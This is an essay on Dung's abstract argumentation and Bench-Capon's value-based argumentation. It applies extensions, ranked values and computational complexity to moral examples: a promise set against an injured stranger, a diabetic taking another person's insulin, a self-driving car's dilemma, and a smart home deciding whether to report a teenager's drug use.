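# Abstract argumentation as a way to judge a whole set of moral arguments at once

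## What an argument graph is and how it is judged

Abstract argumentation is a theory about which arguments a reasoner can accept when some of them conflict. It represents the arguments as a graph, in which each argument is a point and each conflict is an arrow between two points, and uses the pattern of arrows to work out which arguments can be accepted together. Phan Minh Dung set the theory out for computer scientists in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). He wanted a single account of the many systems that draw conclusions by default and withdraw them when better information arrives, and he tried it on problems from game theory and on the matching of couples. He did not apply it to ethics, but it matters a good deal for moral questions that the theory's results depend only on the finished graph, and not on the order in which people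 thought of the arguments.

People often deliberate in a way that lets the order of the arguments affect their conclusion. Someone who weighs moral arguments one at a time, letting each argument she has already accepted count against the next, may reach different conclusions depending on which argument she considers first. Two equally careful people could hear the same arguments and disagree only because they heard them in a different order.

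In a simple example of the method, a woman has promised to meet a friend and comes across an injured stranger on her way. Four arguments bear on what she should do.

| Argument | Content | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| P | Keep the promise to meet the friend. | Q |
| Q | Stay with the injured stranger. | P, R |
| R | An ambulance crew is with the stranger. | S |
| S | The crew has been called away. | none |

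P and Q attack each other because she cannot do both. R attacks Q because her reason for staying no longer holds if a crew is there. Q does not attack R, since wanting to help is no evidence that the crew is absent. S, the news that the crew has left, attacks R. R does not attack S, since the crew's earlier arrival does not show that it is still there.

Suppose a reasoner accepts each argument as it comes up, unless it conflicts (in either direction) with one she has already accepted, and never revises a decision. If she hears P, R, Q and S in that order, she accepts P and R, refuses Q, and then refuses S because it conflicts with R. She ends with {P, R}. If S and P come first, she ends with {P, S}, and if S and Q come first, with {Q, S}. Of the 24 possible orders, nine lead to {P, R}, six to {P, S} and nine to {Q, S}. The outcome {P, R} is plainly bad, because she goes to her friend believing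 that a crew is looking after the stranger, although she has heard that the crew left and has no reply to it.

This rule is crude, since sensible people do drop a belief when they meet a good objection. Suppose instead that she accepts a new argument unless one she already accepts attacks it, and that on accepting it she drops any argument it attacks. She now always ends up with S and without R, but the order still matters. If she hears Q, P, R, S, she accepts Q and rejects P because of Q, then drops Q when she hears R, and drops R when she hears S. She is left with {S} and no view about what to do, whereas if she had heard S and P first, she would have gone to her friend. She never reconsidered P after dropping Q, her reason for rejecting it. She needs a way to assess all four arguments together.

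### Defence and the three kinds of extension

An *argument graph* (Dung's own term is "argumentation framework") consists of a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. Dung ignores an argument's contents and considers only what it attacks and what attacks it. His theory therefore does not distinguish a solemn promise from a casual one, and any ranking of the values behind them has to be added to it. In the handbook chapter *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin describe a process with three steps, in which someone builds arguments and attacks from what they know, evaluates the graph, and then draws conclusions from the result. They warn against treating the middle step as a complete theory of arguing. That warning matters in ethics, where much of the dispute is about what attacks what.

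An *attack* is a directed conflict in which whoever accepts the attacker cannot accept its target. The direction often comes from the way arguments are built. Young (2018), in *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory*, gives the example of an argument that Mary does not limit her phone use and therefore has a large bill. An objector replies that Mary has a speech disorder and therefore does limit her phone use. The objection contradicts an assumption of the original argument, but the original conclusion about the bill contradicts nothing in the objection, so the arrow runs only from the objection to the original argument.

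A set of arguments is *free of internal attack* if no member attacks itself or another member. All three of the one-by-one reasoner's endpoints, including {P, R}, pass this test. Her endpoints are exactly the largest sets that pass. Every argument she left out conflicted with one she had accepted, so she could not have added more, and she can reach any of the largest sets by hearing its members first. Baroni and colleagues list the rule of taking a largest set free of internal attack under the name naive semantics and call it "a sort of greedy strategy". They see its weakness as ignoring the direction of the attacks, and {P, R} is a problem only because of that direction.

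*Defence* takes the direction of attacks into account. A set of arguments E defends an argument X if some member of E attacks each argument that attacks X. F(E) is the set of all arguments that E defends. A set E is *admissible* if no member attacks another member or itself and E defends all of its members, so that E ⊆ F(E). The set {P, R} is not admissible because S attacks R and neither P nor R attacks S. The set {P, S} is admissible because P attacks its only attacker, Q, and nothing attacks S. The set {Q, S} is also admissible because Q attacks P and S attacks R, which are the two attackers of Q. Q alone is not admissible because it does not attack R. The empty set is admissible in every graph because it has no members to defend, so the example has five admissible sets: {}, {S}, {P}, {P, S} and {Q, S}.

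A *semantics* is a rule that picks out certain sets of arguments as acceptable, and these sets are its *extensions*. Three of Dung's semantics matter here.

The *grounded extension* is the most cautious. To compute it in a finite graph, start from the empty set and apply F until nothing changes. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only the arguments that have no attackers, and F({}) = {S}. The next step is to find what {S} defends. It does not defend P, because S does not attack P's attacker Q. It does not defend Q, because S attacks only one of Q's two attackers, R, and not P. It does not defend R, because R's attacker is S itself. So F({S}) = {S}, and the computation stops. If P is deleted from the graph, the computation takes a second step. S is still the only argument without attackers, but Q's only remaining attacker is R, which S attacks. So F({S}) = {Q, S}, which means that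 the woman should stay with the stranger if she made no promise.

A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The example has two, {P, S} and {Q, S}. A *stable extension* is a set with no internal attacks that attacks every argument outside it, so it leaves no argument undecided. Both preferred extensions are also stable, because P and Q attack each other and S attacks R.

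When a graph has several extensions, an argument can be accepted in two standard senses. It is *sceptically accepted* if it belongs to every extension and *credulously accepted* if it belongs to at least one. Under the preferred semantics, S is sceptically accepted, P and Q are only credulously accepted, and R is not accepted in either sense. Many authors label the arguments instead. Relative to the grounded extension, S is "in", R is "out" because an accepted argument attacks it, and P and Q are "undecided".

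So judging the graph as a whole removes the outcome that rested on a refuted argument and keeps the tie between the promise and the stranger. That seems right, because the four arguments contain no information about which duty is weightier, and a method that picked one would have to rely on something outside them. The Nixon diamond, an old example in the literature, has the same shape. One argument concludes that Richard Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and the other concludes that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Each argument attacks the other, each alone forms a preferred extension, and the grounded extension is empty.

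### What order-independence promises

Dung began from the proverb that the one who has the last word laughs best, but the order in which arguments are made does not matter in his formal theory. His illustration is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One says that his government cannot negotiate with a government that does not recognise it. The other replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either. The first speaker then says that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition, and if the exchange stops there, he wins. In the graph, having the last word means having an argument that no other argument attacks. The first speaker could have opened with his winning remark, and the arrows would be the same.

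If the set of arguments, the record of attacks among them, and the semantics are all fixed, the order in which the arguments arrive does not affect which extensions the semantics yields once all of them have arrived, because its only input is the arguments and the attacks. It is easy to read more into this claim than it contains.

For one thing, it covers only the complete graph. Young models a dialogue in progress as the part of the graph that contains the arguments mentioned so far. The grounded extension of that part is what a person would believe at that point if they recomputed it after each new argument.

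| Arguments heard | Order P, Q, R, S | Order S, Q, R, P |
|---|---|---|
| One | {P} | {S} |
| Two | {} | {Q, S} |
| Three | {P, R} | {Q, S} |
| Four | {S} | {S} |

Someone who stops after three arguments goes to meet the friend in one case and stays with the stranger in the other. The two cases lead to the same decision only after the last argument.

The claim also assumes that the order in which a person hears the arguments doesn't affect what goes into the graph. Someone who hears P first may never look for R, or may draw an attack as mutual that she would have drawn as one-way if she had heard the arguments in a different order. The theory then judges a graph that already depends on the order. Even when the graph is fixed, only the list of extensions is independent of order. If there are two extensions and she acts on whichever occurred to her first, her action can still depend on the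 order.

### When an extension exists and when it is the only one

*Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2010) lists the basic facts that Dung proved. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension. It may have zero, one, or many stable extensions. Every stable extension is preferred, and every preferred extension contains the grounded one.

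Adding arguments to a set E never removes any from F(E), the set of arguments E defends. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, therefore gives a rising chain of sets, and in a finite graph the chain must stop growing at some set G with F(G) = G. Any other set S with F(S) = S contains the empty set, so it also contains F({}), F(F({})), and so on up to G. G is therefore the unique smallest set that F leaves unchanged. It also contains no internal attacks, because the empty set has none and applying F never introduces one. If E has no internal attacks and defends arguments X and Y, then X cannot attack Y, since E would have to attack X to defend Y, and would then have to attack one of its own members to defend X.

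Preferred extensions always exist because the empty set is admissible, and one can keep enlarging an admissible set until no larger admissible set contains it. Dung proved in his Fundamental Lemma that if an admissible set defends an argument, adding that argument produces another admissible set, which still defends every other argument the original set defended. This is why every preferred extension contains the grounded extension.

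The strongest result concerns graphs without cycles, in which no trail of attacks leads back to its starting point. Dung showed that if such a graph is finite, the grounded, preferred and stable semantics all give the same single extension. (His theorem also covers infinite graphs with no endless backward chain of attackers.) To see why this holds for a finite graph, we can walk backwards from any argument to an attacker, then to one of that attacker's attackers, and so on. The walk can never revisit an argument, so it must end at one with no attackers. We can accept all the unattacked arguments, reject those they attack, delete both groups, and repeat on what is left, which again has no cycles. Every argument ends up either accepted or rejected. The accepted ones form the grounded extension, and they attack every other argument, so no other extension can contain all of them and more.

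Judging the whole set at once helps most in a graph of this sort. Without the promise, the example is a simple chain in which S attacks R and R attacks Q. Someone who judges the arguments one by one can still go wrong, because she ends with {R} if she hears R first, whereas the graph's only extension is {Q, S}.

When there are ties, the grounded extension can be more cautious than seems sensible. We can see this by putting P back and adding two arguments, T, "go home for dinner as usual", and U, "tell the family to start without her". P and Q both attack T, since she will be elsewhere on either plan, and we assume that T does not attack them back because it is only a habit. T attacks U. The preferred extensions are now {P, S, U} and {Q, S, U}. Both contain U, so she ought to send the message whatever she decides about the friend and the stranger. But the grounded extension is still {S}, because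 U can't be defended against T without first accepting P or Q. A reasoner who wants to keep what all the reasonable positions have in common should therefore use sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics, although this takes more computation, as discussed below.

### When every attack is mutual

How much judging the whole graph removes depends on the one-way attacks. Suppose that R and S in the example are instead the reports of two bystanders who contradict each other, one saying that the crew is still there and the other that it has gone, so that R now attacks S as well. Then {P, R} can defend itself, because R attacks S, its only attacker. The preferred extensions are {P, R}, {P, S} and {Q, S}. These are exactly the sets the one-by-one reasoner could end up with, so judging the whole graph removes none of them. The grounded extension is empty.

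*Symmetric Argumentation Frameworks*, by Coste-Marquis, Devred and Marquis, studies finite graphs in which all attacks are mutual and no argument attacks itself. The coincidence holds in all of them. If an outside argument attacks a member of a set free of internal attack, that member attacks it back, so the set defends all its members and is admissible. The largest admissible sets are therefore the largest sets free of internal attack, which are the endpoints of the one-by-one reasoner. These sets are also stable, because any argument left out must conflict with some member, or it could join, and that member attacks it. The grounded extension contains only the arguments with no attackers. Since attacks are mutual, these arguments attack nothing and so defend no others, and F stops after one step. The paper shows that the grounded extension is also exactly what the preferred extensions have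 in common, so the family dinner problem cannot arise here.

In such a graph, the method rules out none of the outcomes that someone could reach by careless reasoning that depends on the order in which she considers the arguments. It does list all of them, whereas someone who takes the arguments one by one sees only the outcome she reached and may think it is the only one. That is useful, but less so than the example of the promise might have suggested.

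Moral disagreement produces many mutual attacks, because "do this" and "do that" exclude each other. Symmetric graphs allow no one-way attacks, which Baroni and colleagues consider a serious limit on what these graphs can model. They also report that, in many formal systems, if arguments attack one another only by reaching contradictory conclusions, a one-way attack can arise only where a preference between the arguments cancels one of the two attacks. A one-way attack can also target a step inside an argument, as R does when it takes away the reason for staying. A moral debate that consists only of opposing conclusions, with no dispute about facts or inferences and no order among the values at stake, will not rule out any self-consistent position.

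In graphs of mixed attacks, every stable extension is one of the one-by-one reasoner's endpoints, because it conflicts with every argument it leaves out. The stable semantics can therefore rule out some of her endpoints but cannot add new ones. A preferred extension that is not stable may be smaller than any of her endpoints, since it can leave out arguments she would have accepted.

### Odd cycles

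That difference is clearest when attacks run in a circle of odd length. Suppose X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, and Z attacks X. The set {X} attacks Y but not Z, and the other two singletons fail similarly. Any two of the three conflict, and the empty set attacks nothing, so there is no stable extension. The only preferred extension is the empty set. The one-by-one reasoner would have accepted whichever argument she heard first without noticing a problem.

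Dung used a matching problem to argue that a graph can lack a stable extension without containing a mistake. Five people are looking for partners. A man and a woman love each other, and the other three form a triangle in which each loves the next person round. Each possible couple is an argument, and one couple attacks another if they share a member who would rather be in the attacking couple. The three couples inside the triangle therefore attack each other in a circle. The only preferred extension contains just the couple who love each other, and there is no stable extension. Dung remarked that if anything is wrong, it is the situation and not the graph. He also gave a weightier example from economics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard solutions of cooperative games correspond exactly to stable extensions. The two believed that every such game had a solution, but some twenty years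 later a ten-person game was found that has none, and it models a meaningful economic system.

An argument that attacks itself is a cycle of length one. Moral philosophy has a few, such as the thesis that nobody should trust any argument about morality. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses the smallest case, in which *a* attacks both itself and *b*. No stable extension exists, and the only preferred extension is empty. This is a little uncomfortable, because an argument that no one could accept keeps *b* from being accepted.

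More strangely, stable semantics can also force a choice between two arguments for a reason unrelated to their conflict. In an example from Cayrol and colleagues, A and B attack each other, B attacks C, and C, D and F attack one another in a circle (C attacks D, D attacks F, F attacks C). The preferred extensions are {A} and {B, D}. Only {B, D} is stable, because accepting B rules out C and so breaks the circle. Anyone who insists on a stable extension must therefore accept B and reject A because of a circle of arguments that attack neither of them. This seems a good reason to use preferred rather than stable semantics for moral arguments, although it sometimes leaves questions open.

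Richardson's theorem about directed graphs, which Zhang and Liu apply to arguments, guarantees a stable extension in every finite graph without an odd cycle. Cayrol and colleagues add, from work by Dunne and Bench-Capon, that the preferred and stable extensions of such a graph coincide. They also report that a graph without even cycles has only one preferred extension, so a tie requires an even cycle. The promise example has a single cycle, between P and Q, of length two, which is why it has a tie and why its preferred extensions are all stable. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The graph of three mutually exclusive plans contains odd cycles, but each plan by itself is a stable extension because every attack among them is mutual. Zhang and Liu give the newest and widest conditions for agreement, which include both Dung's condition and the one based on mutual attacks as special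 cases.

### The cost of a verdict

Finding the grounded extension takes little computation. Each round of applying F adds at least one argument or ends the computation, so a graph of n arguments needs at most n rounds that add arguments, and each round only requires checking the attacks. The task is therefore in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by a power of the size of the input.

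Preferred extensions are harder to compute, partly because there can be so many. Twenty separate dilemmas, each made of two arguments that attack each other, give a graph of forty arguments with 2²⁰ preferred extensions, a little over a million. The grounded extension of the same graph is empty, which takes only one step to find.

Even questions that do not ask for the whole list are hard in the worst case. Deciding whether some preferred extension contains a given argument is NP-complete. A yes has a short proof, namely an admissible set containing the argument, but no known method finds such a set quickly on all graphs. Checking that a given set is a preferred extension is coNP-complete, so a no has a short proof, either a larger admissible set or an attack that the set fails to answer. Deciding whether a graph has any stable extension is also NP-complete. Sceptical acceptance under the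 preferred semantics is harder still. Refuting it requires finding an extension that omits the argument and then confirming that this extension is preferred, which is already a hard problem. Deciding sceptical acceptance is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP and coNP. Zhang and Liu note that deciding whether the preferred and stable extensions of a finite graph agree is complete for the same class.

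These are worst cases. The example of the woman with the promise can be worked out by hand, and some large graphs are easy too. A graph without cycles needs only the grounded computation. If all attacks are mutual and no argument attacks itself, the one-by-one reasoner's method is efficient, because a single pass through the arguments, in any order, gives a preferred extension.

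## The taken insulin and the ranking of values

The example of the promise and the injured stranger ended in a tie because nothing in the graph ranked keeping a promise against helping someone in need. Value-based argumentation lets a person who has such a ranking use it to break the tie. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, developed the approach for disputes in law and ethics, where people can agree on the facts and the arguments and still disagree about what to do. He took the central idea from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that the strength of an argument depends on its audience. Suppose one person wants higher taxes for the sake of equality and another wants lower taxes for the sake of enterprise. Each can grant that the other's policy would work and that both goals are good, so that they disagree only about which goal matters more.

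The main example in Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) comes from Jules Coleman's *Risks and Wrongs* (1992) and George Christie's discussion of it in *The Notion of an Ideal Audience in Legal Argument* (2000). Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, before he collapses into a coma. She is out, and he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation.

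| Argument | Content | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hal is justified, because a person may use another's property to save his own life. | life | none |
| B | It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. | property | A |
| C | If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. | property | B |
| D | Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty. | life | C |

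Coleman concludes from the first three arguments that Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. Christie added argument D, reasoning that if a poor Hal would owe nothing, a rich Hal should not have to pay either.

A value-based framework consists of an argument graph, a set of values, a label on each argument for the value it promotes, and a set of *audiences*. An audience is a person or group identified by how it ranks the values. An attack fails for an audience that ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, and otherwise succeeds. Attacks therefore succeed between arguments that share a value or whose values the audience has not ranked against each other. To judge the graph for an audience, we delete the failed attacks and apply Dung's rules to what remains, which *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) calls the defeat graph.

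In Dung's theory nobody can accept both an argument and its attacker, but in value-based argumentation an audience can accept both if the attack fails. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, give the example of Sarah, who cannot afford a holiday if she buys a new car. If she prefers the holiday, she can ignore the objection and keep driving her old car.

We can now judge Hal's case in three ways.

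| Ranking | D against C | C against B | B against A | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No values | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | {B, D} |
| Life above property | succeeds | succeeds | fails | {A, B, D} |
| Property above life | fails | succeeds | succeeds | {A, C, D} |

Without values, D defeats C, so B defeats A and Hal's justification fails. But both audiences accept the justification. People who put life first accept that infringing property rights is wrong, but don't think this is enough to condemn Hal. People who put property first think D is too weak to defeat C, and C then defeats B.

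Bench-Capon points out this reversal. D can undermine A only if D defeats C and B defeats A. D defeats C only if the audience doesn't rank property above life, and B defeats A only if it doesn't rank life above property. An audience that ranks one value above the other therefore blocks one of the two attacks. In Dung's original theory every attack succeeds, so the theory combines two attacks that no strict ranking would allow together.

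### Acceptance by every audience and by some

Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does, and *indefensible* if none does, though he often uses "subjectively acceptable" only for arguments that some audiences accept and others don't. In the graph of four arguments, A and D are objectively acceptable, while whether an audience accepts B or C depends on how it ranks the values. The two audiences therefore agree that Hal could take the insulin but disagree about whether he has to pay.

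"Every audience" here must mean every audience with a strict ranking. Someone who thinks life and property cannot be compared has no preference that could block an attack, so she rejects A, as in the graph without values. Papers differ on whether she counts as an audience. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* requires an audience to rank all the values in a single order, while *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) allows partial rankings and calls the complete ones "specific". "Objective" is therefore a rather strong word for agreement among people who have all ranked the values.

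A strict ranking guarantees a single preferred extension, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. In any other cycle, an argument with the cycle's lowest-ranked value attacks one with a higher value, and this attack fails. Every cycle therefore breaks, and Dung's result for finite graphs without cycles gives a single extension. For someone with a fixed ranking and a complete graph, this removes the ties that could let the order of the arguments affect her choice.

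Bench-Capon thinks a cycle of arguments with the same value is a sign of faulty reasoning, because people should resolve such dilemmas before they argue about what to do. That seems too optimistic for ethics. If a doctor has one dose and two dying patients, the arguments for treating each patient attack each other even though both promote life, and this can happen without anyone reasoning badly.

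Finding the extension for a known audience is quick. When the audience is unknown, there may be many rankings to try. Two values have only two strict rankings, but ten have 3,628,800. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's survey reports that deciding subjective acceptance is NP-complete and deciding objective acceptance is coNP-complete. A single ranking that leads to acceptance proves that an argument is subjectively accepted, and a single ranking that leads to rejection proves that it is not objectively accepted. In practice, most disputes involve few values. When tracing attacks back from an argument, one can also stop as soon as a value comes up again after a different one, as life does at D.

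### How the verdict depends on the list of arguments

Bench-Capon then adds more arguments to the case. Argument E, based on property, attacks D on the grounds that we prosecute starving people who steal food, and A attacks E. Adding E doesn't help someone who wants Hal to pay, because an audience that puts life first ignores E's attack on D, and one that puts property first accepts C even without E.

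Argument F, that Hal has put Carla's own life in danger, is a more serious attack on A. Since F and A both promote life, no ranking can block this attack. C attacks F because proper compensation would remove the danger, but C is a property argument. G, a statement of fact that Carla has plenty of insulin, also attacks F. The table gives the status of A, Hal's justification, as the graph grows.

| Arguments in the graph | No values | Life first | Property first |
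|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| A to C | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| A to D | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| A to F | undecided | rejected | accepted |
| A to G | undecided | accepted | accepted |

The row for A to F is strange because Hal's argument is based on the importance of life, yet only audiences that rank property above life accept it. This happens because C is the only reply to F, and C doesn't defeat F for audiences that put life first.

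G restores agreement because Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest. An audience may choose which good to prefer, but denying a fact because one dislikes its consequences is wishful thinking. Ranking fact highest doesn't settle disputes about the facts. If another argument, H, denies that Carla has plenty of insulin, then G and H attack each other and both have the value of fact. Each ranking now gives two extensions. People who put property first accept A in both, but people who put life first accept A only in the extension that contains G.

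Bench-Capon's earlier paper, *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), reached a different verdict on the same case. Its main graph has six arguments, including one that Hal has endangered Carla and another that nobody should save his own life by endangering someone else's. In that graph, audiences with either ranking reject Hal's unqualified justification and accept that he may take the insulin only if he replaces it. The difference comes partly from how Bench-Capon divided the same moral considerations into arguments, though both divisions are reasonable. In 2002 a single property argument, that Hal is justified only if he compensates Carla, attacks his justification and also answers the worry about her safety. In 2003 he split this into B, which attacks Hal, and C, which defends him. An audience that puts property first uses the combined argument against Hal in 2002, but in 2003 it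 uses C to defeat B.

The verdict also depends on how the values are labelled. Suppose B protects an owner's control over her property and C protects her from financial loss. An audience that ranks control highest then rejects A, because B defeats A and C no longer defeats B. A is no longer objectively acceptable, even though no argument or attack has changed. Bench-Capon notes that if every argument has its own value, an argument with an attacker can never be objectively acceptable, because some audience will rank the attacker's value highest. So the claim that a verdict holds under every ranking assumes a particular list of values, and coarser lists make such verdicts easier to get.

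### Hal's case as a choice between actions

C defends Hal only if he pays. The graph of four arguments cannot represent whether he can pay, so an audience that puts property first accepts his justification even if he has no money. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon rebuilt the case so that the arguments depend on the circumstances.

They describe each person by whether he or she has insulin, has money and is alive. Hal starts without insulin and Carla with some, so there are four starting points, depending on who has money. They then work out where each action leads and build arguments from a template: in these circumstances, someone should do this action, to bring about this result, which promotes this value. A negative version recommends an action that avoids harm to a value. The attacks come from seventeen standard questions, such as whether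 the action is possible and whether it has bad side effects. This produces thirteen arguments.

The values are life and freedom, where freedom means having money to act with. Atkinson and Bench-Capon count them separately for each person, so Hal's life is one value and Carla's life another. They assume that everyone ranks a person's life above that same person's freedom. For the moral judgement, they use an impartial ranking because, before the accident, anyone might turn out to be Hal or Carla. In this ranking, the two lives are equal, the two freedoms are equal, and both lives rank above both freedoms.

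| Who has money | Should Hal take the insulin? | Should he compensate Carla? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | he cannot |
| Only Carla | yes | he cannot |
| Only Hal | yes | yes |
| Both | yes | undecided |

This is much closer to how people would normally discuss the case. If neither has money, Carla cannot replace the insulin and will die, so Hal's need does not justify taking it. If both have money, there is one argument that Hal should pay and another that Carla should buy her own replacement. These attack each other, and since the impartial ranking treats the two people's freedoms as equal, there are two extensions. The guarantee of a single extension applied only to strict rankings, and a ranking that treats people equally is not strict.

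The case where neither Hal nor Carla has money doesn't also produce a tie, even though one life is at stake on each side, because the attack runs only one way, from the argument about Carla's life to the argument for taking the insulin. Atkinson and Bench-Capon draw attacks from the questions people ask about a proposed action, and here the proposal is that Hal take the insulin. If they had also drawn the reverse attack, on the ground that leaving the insulin would kill Hal, there would be two extensions. So the ruling against Hal depends on which action people treat as the proposal.

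Hal also has to act without knowing whether Carla has money. If he has none, the impartial ranking requires him to take the insulin when she has money and leave it when she doesn't. He can justify taking it in both cases only by ranking his own life above hers. To justify leaving it in both cases, he would have to rank her freedom above his life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think it unreasonable to demand this, so they call taking the insulin morally excusable, though not morally correct. If Hal does have money, he should take the insulin and pay. Refusing to pay could be right only if Carla also had money, and refusing without knowing this would mean ranking his own freedom above her life.

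Atkinson and Bench-Capon use further rankings to distinguish kinds of conduct. A self-interested Hal ranks both lives above both freedoms, but puts his own life above Carla's and his own freedom above hers. A noble Hal also ranks lives above freedoms, but puts Carla first in each case. A selfish Hal puts his own freedom above Carla's life, while a sacrificial Hal puts her freedom above his own life. When the impartial ranking leaves a choice open, they call an action excusable if the self-interested ranking supports it and praiseworthy if the noble one does. They do not permit an action that only the selfish ranking supports. These distinctions are useful, but the argument graph does not supply the judgements about rankings that they depend on.

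### A self-driving car in a tunnel

*Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019), a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Vienna, applies the method to a self-driving car. A drunk driver swerves into the car's lane in a tunnel. If the car continues straight, its passenger and the drunk driver will both die. If it turns left, both will live, but the car will kill a motorcyclist. The values are deliberately simplified versions of consequentialism, which favours the best outcome (here the fewest deaths), and deontology, which holds that some actions are wrong in themselves.

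| Argument | Content | Approach | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | The car should never take an action that kills someone. | deontology | b |
| b | The car should change lanes if fewer people will die. | consequentialism | a, e |
| c | Staying in the lane also causes a death, the passenger's. | deontology | a |
| d | Letting someone die is different from killing. | deontology | c |
| e | Cars should protect their passengers, or people won't buy these safer cars. | consequentialism | d |
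| f | The drunk driver, if spared, may cause another accident. | consequentialism | b |
| g | That danger is uncertain, but the extra death is certain. | consequentialism | f |

If deontology ranks higher, the extension is {a, d, e, g} and the car continues straight. If consequentialism ranks higher, the extension is {b, d, g} and the car turns. Both audiences accept d and g, which makes these arguments objectively acceptable, and both reject c and f. The audiences agree on side issues but not on what the car should do. Jeromela later expanded the graph to seventeen arguments, and the choice between a and b still depended on the ranking.

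Even the agreement on d is doubtful. Many consequentialists deny that killing is worse than letting die. They accept d in this graph only because its one attacker, e, loses to b. If we add a consequentialist argument that attacks d on the ground that only the number of deaths matters, d is no longer objectively acceptable. The deontological extension is odd too, because it contains both a, which rules out the turn, and e, which requires the car to protect its passenger. Jeromela acknowledges that deontological arguments could reasonably attack e and says he left those attacks out to keep the graph manageable. In a graph this small, an argument can seem beyond dispute because nobody has added the obvious reply.

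### Whether the ranking is the moral question itself

In the tunnel case, an engineer who asks whether the car should turn learns that it should if consequentialism ranks above deontology. But whether it does is roughly what she wanted to know, and the method doesn't determine the right ranking because it takes the ranking as an input. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's survey has a smaller example about speed cameras, which save lives but intrude on drivers' privacy. With a tight budget and the other values fixed, the choice is to install cameras if life ranks above freedom, and to do nothing if freedom ranks above life.

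Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept that the ranking is a matter of choice. They follow the philosopher John Searle, who argued that our beliefs have to fit the world, while our actions try to make the world fit what we want. On this view, there is one correct answer about what has happened, but rational people can want different futures, much as they can prefer different flavours of ice cream. This is a reasonable account of debates about tax or speed cameras, where a government has to act for people with different priorities. It is less convincing in Hal's case, because someone who thinks Carla's property matters more than Hal's life seems to be making a moral mistake, and few people would call this a difference in taste. Readers who believe ethics has correct answers will want a reason for choosing one ranking over another.

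Bench-Capon's more modest defence, in *Agreeing to Differ*, is that some arguments deserve acceptance however one ranks the values. I think this is right, and it is the main benefit of the method. In the graph of four arguments, Hal and his critics can stop arguing about whether he could take the insulin and concentrate on compensation, the one issue that their ranking affects. They could easily have missed this, since people who disagree about values tend to assume that they disagree about everything that follows. The defence is only as good as the graph, though. As Bench-Capon's 2002 paper explains, anyone who dislikes an objectively acceptable verdict can challenge it by finding an objection that appeals to the same value as the argument it attacks, as F does against A, because no ranking can block such an objection.

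The ranking can also bring back the problem of order. The guarantee of a single extension assumes that a person's ranking is fixed before she judges the graph. But one person might hear about Hal's coma first and come to care more about life, while another hears about Carla's empty cupboard first and comes to care more about property. They could then judge the same finished graph differently. Deleting failed attacks doesn't prevent this, because the order has already affected the ranking that decides which attacks fail.

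## A smart home and the choice between rival extensions

In the insulin case, each person's ranking of the two values led to a single verdict. A machine that serves several parties has no ranking of its own, and the parties may disagree about which values matter most. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose a moral adviser for such machines, named after the cricket who advises Pinocchio. Each party supplies its norms in advance. A program representing that party turns them into arguments, and the adviser judges the resulting graph.

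Liao and colleagues use the example of a family home with built-in cameras and air monitoring. The system detects signs of marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. Liao and colleagues don't want to settle the matter by majority vote or by automatically favoring the law or any other party.

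| Argument | Source | Content | Values | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | parents | Do not call the police. This is bad behaviour, so the parents should know, and once they know, the police need not. | health, responsibility, autonomy | B |
| B | law | Call the police. A minor who smokes marijuana acts illegally, and the police should hear of illegal acts. | health, legality | A, C |
| C | manufacturer | Do not call the police. A company should do good to its customers, and so should not report them unless the law requires it. | good to consumers, privacy | B |
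| D | child | Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal. | none | B |
| E | sensors and background knowledge | The smoking is recreational. | none | D |

A and C each attack B, and B attacks both of them, because their conclusions contradict B's. D attacks only B's step from smoking to illegality. E attacks D because D assumes that the purpose is medical.

Nothing attacks E, so every preferred extension contains it and none contains D. B conflicts with A and C, which do not conflict with each other. The two preferred extensions are {B, E}, under which the house should call the police, and {A, C, E}, under which it should not. To find the grounded extension, we start with E, the only argument without attackers. E does not defend B, because it attacks only one of B's three attackers, and it does not defend A or C, because it does not attack B. The grounded extension is therefore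 {E}, on which the smoking is recreational but whether to call the police remains undecided.

Without E, the argument based on the sensor reading, nothing attacks D, so D defeats B, and {A, C, D} is the only preferred extension and also the grounded one. The house would then have a clear instruction not to call the police. Learning that the child has no medical excuse instead produces a tie between rival extensions.

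The cautious verdict also settles so little partly because of how Liao and colleagues divided the arguments. A includes the undisputed step that the parents should be alerted. If the graph listed this step as a separate argument, it would have no attackers and would join E in the grounded extension. The cautious verdict would then be to alert the parents, though it would still leave open whether to call the police.

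### From a ranking of values to a ranking of sets

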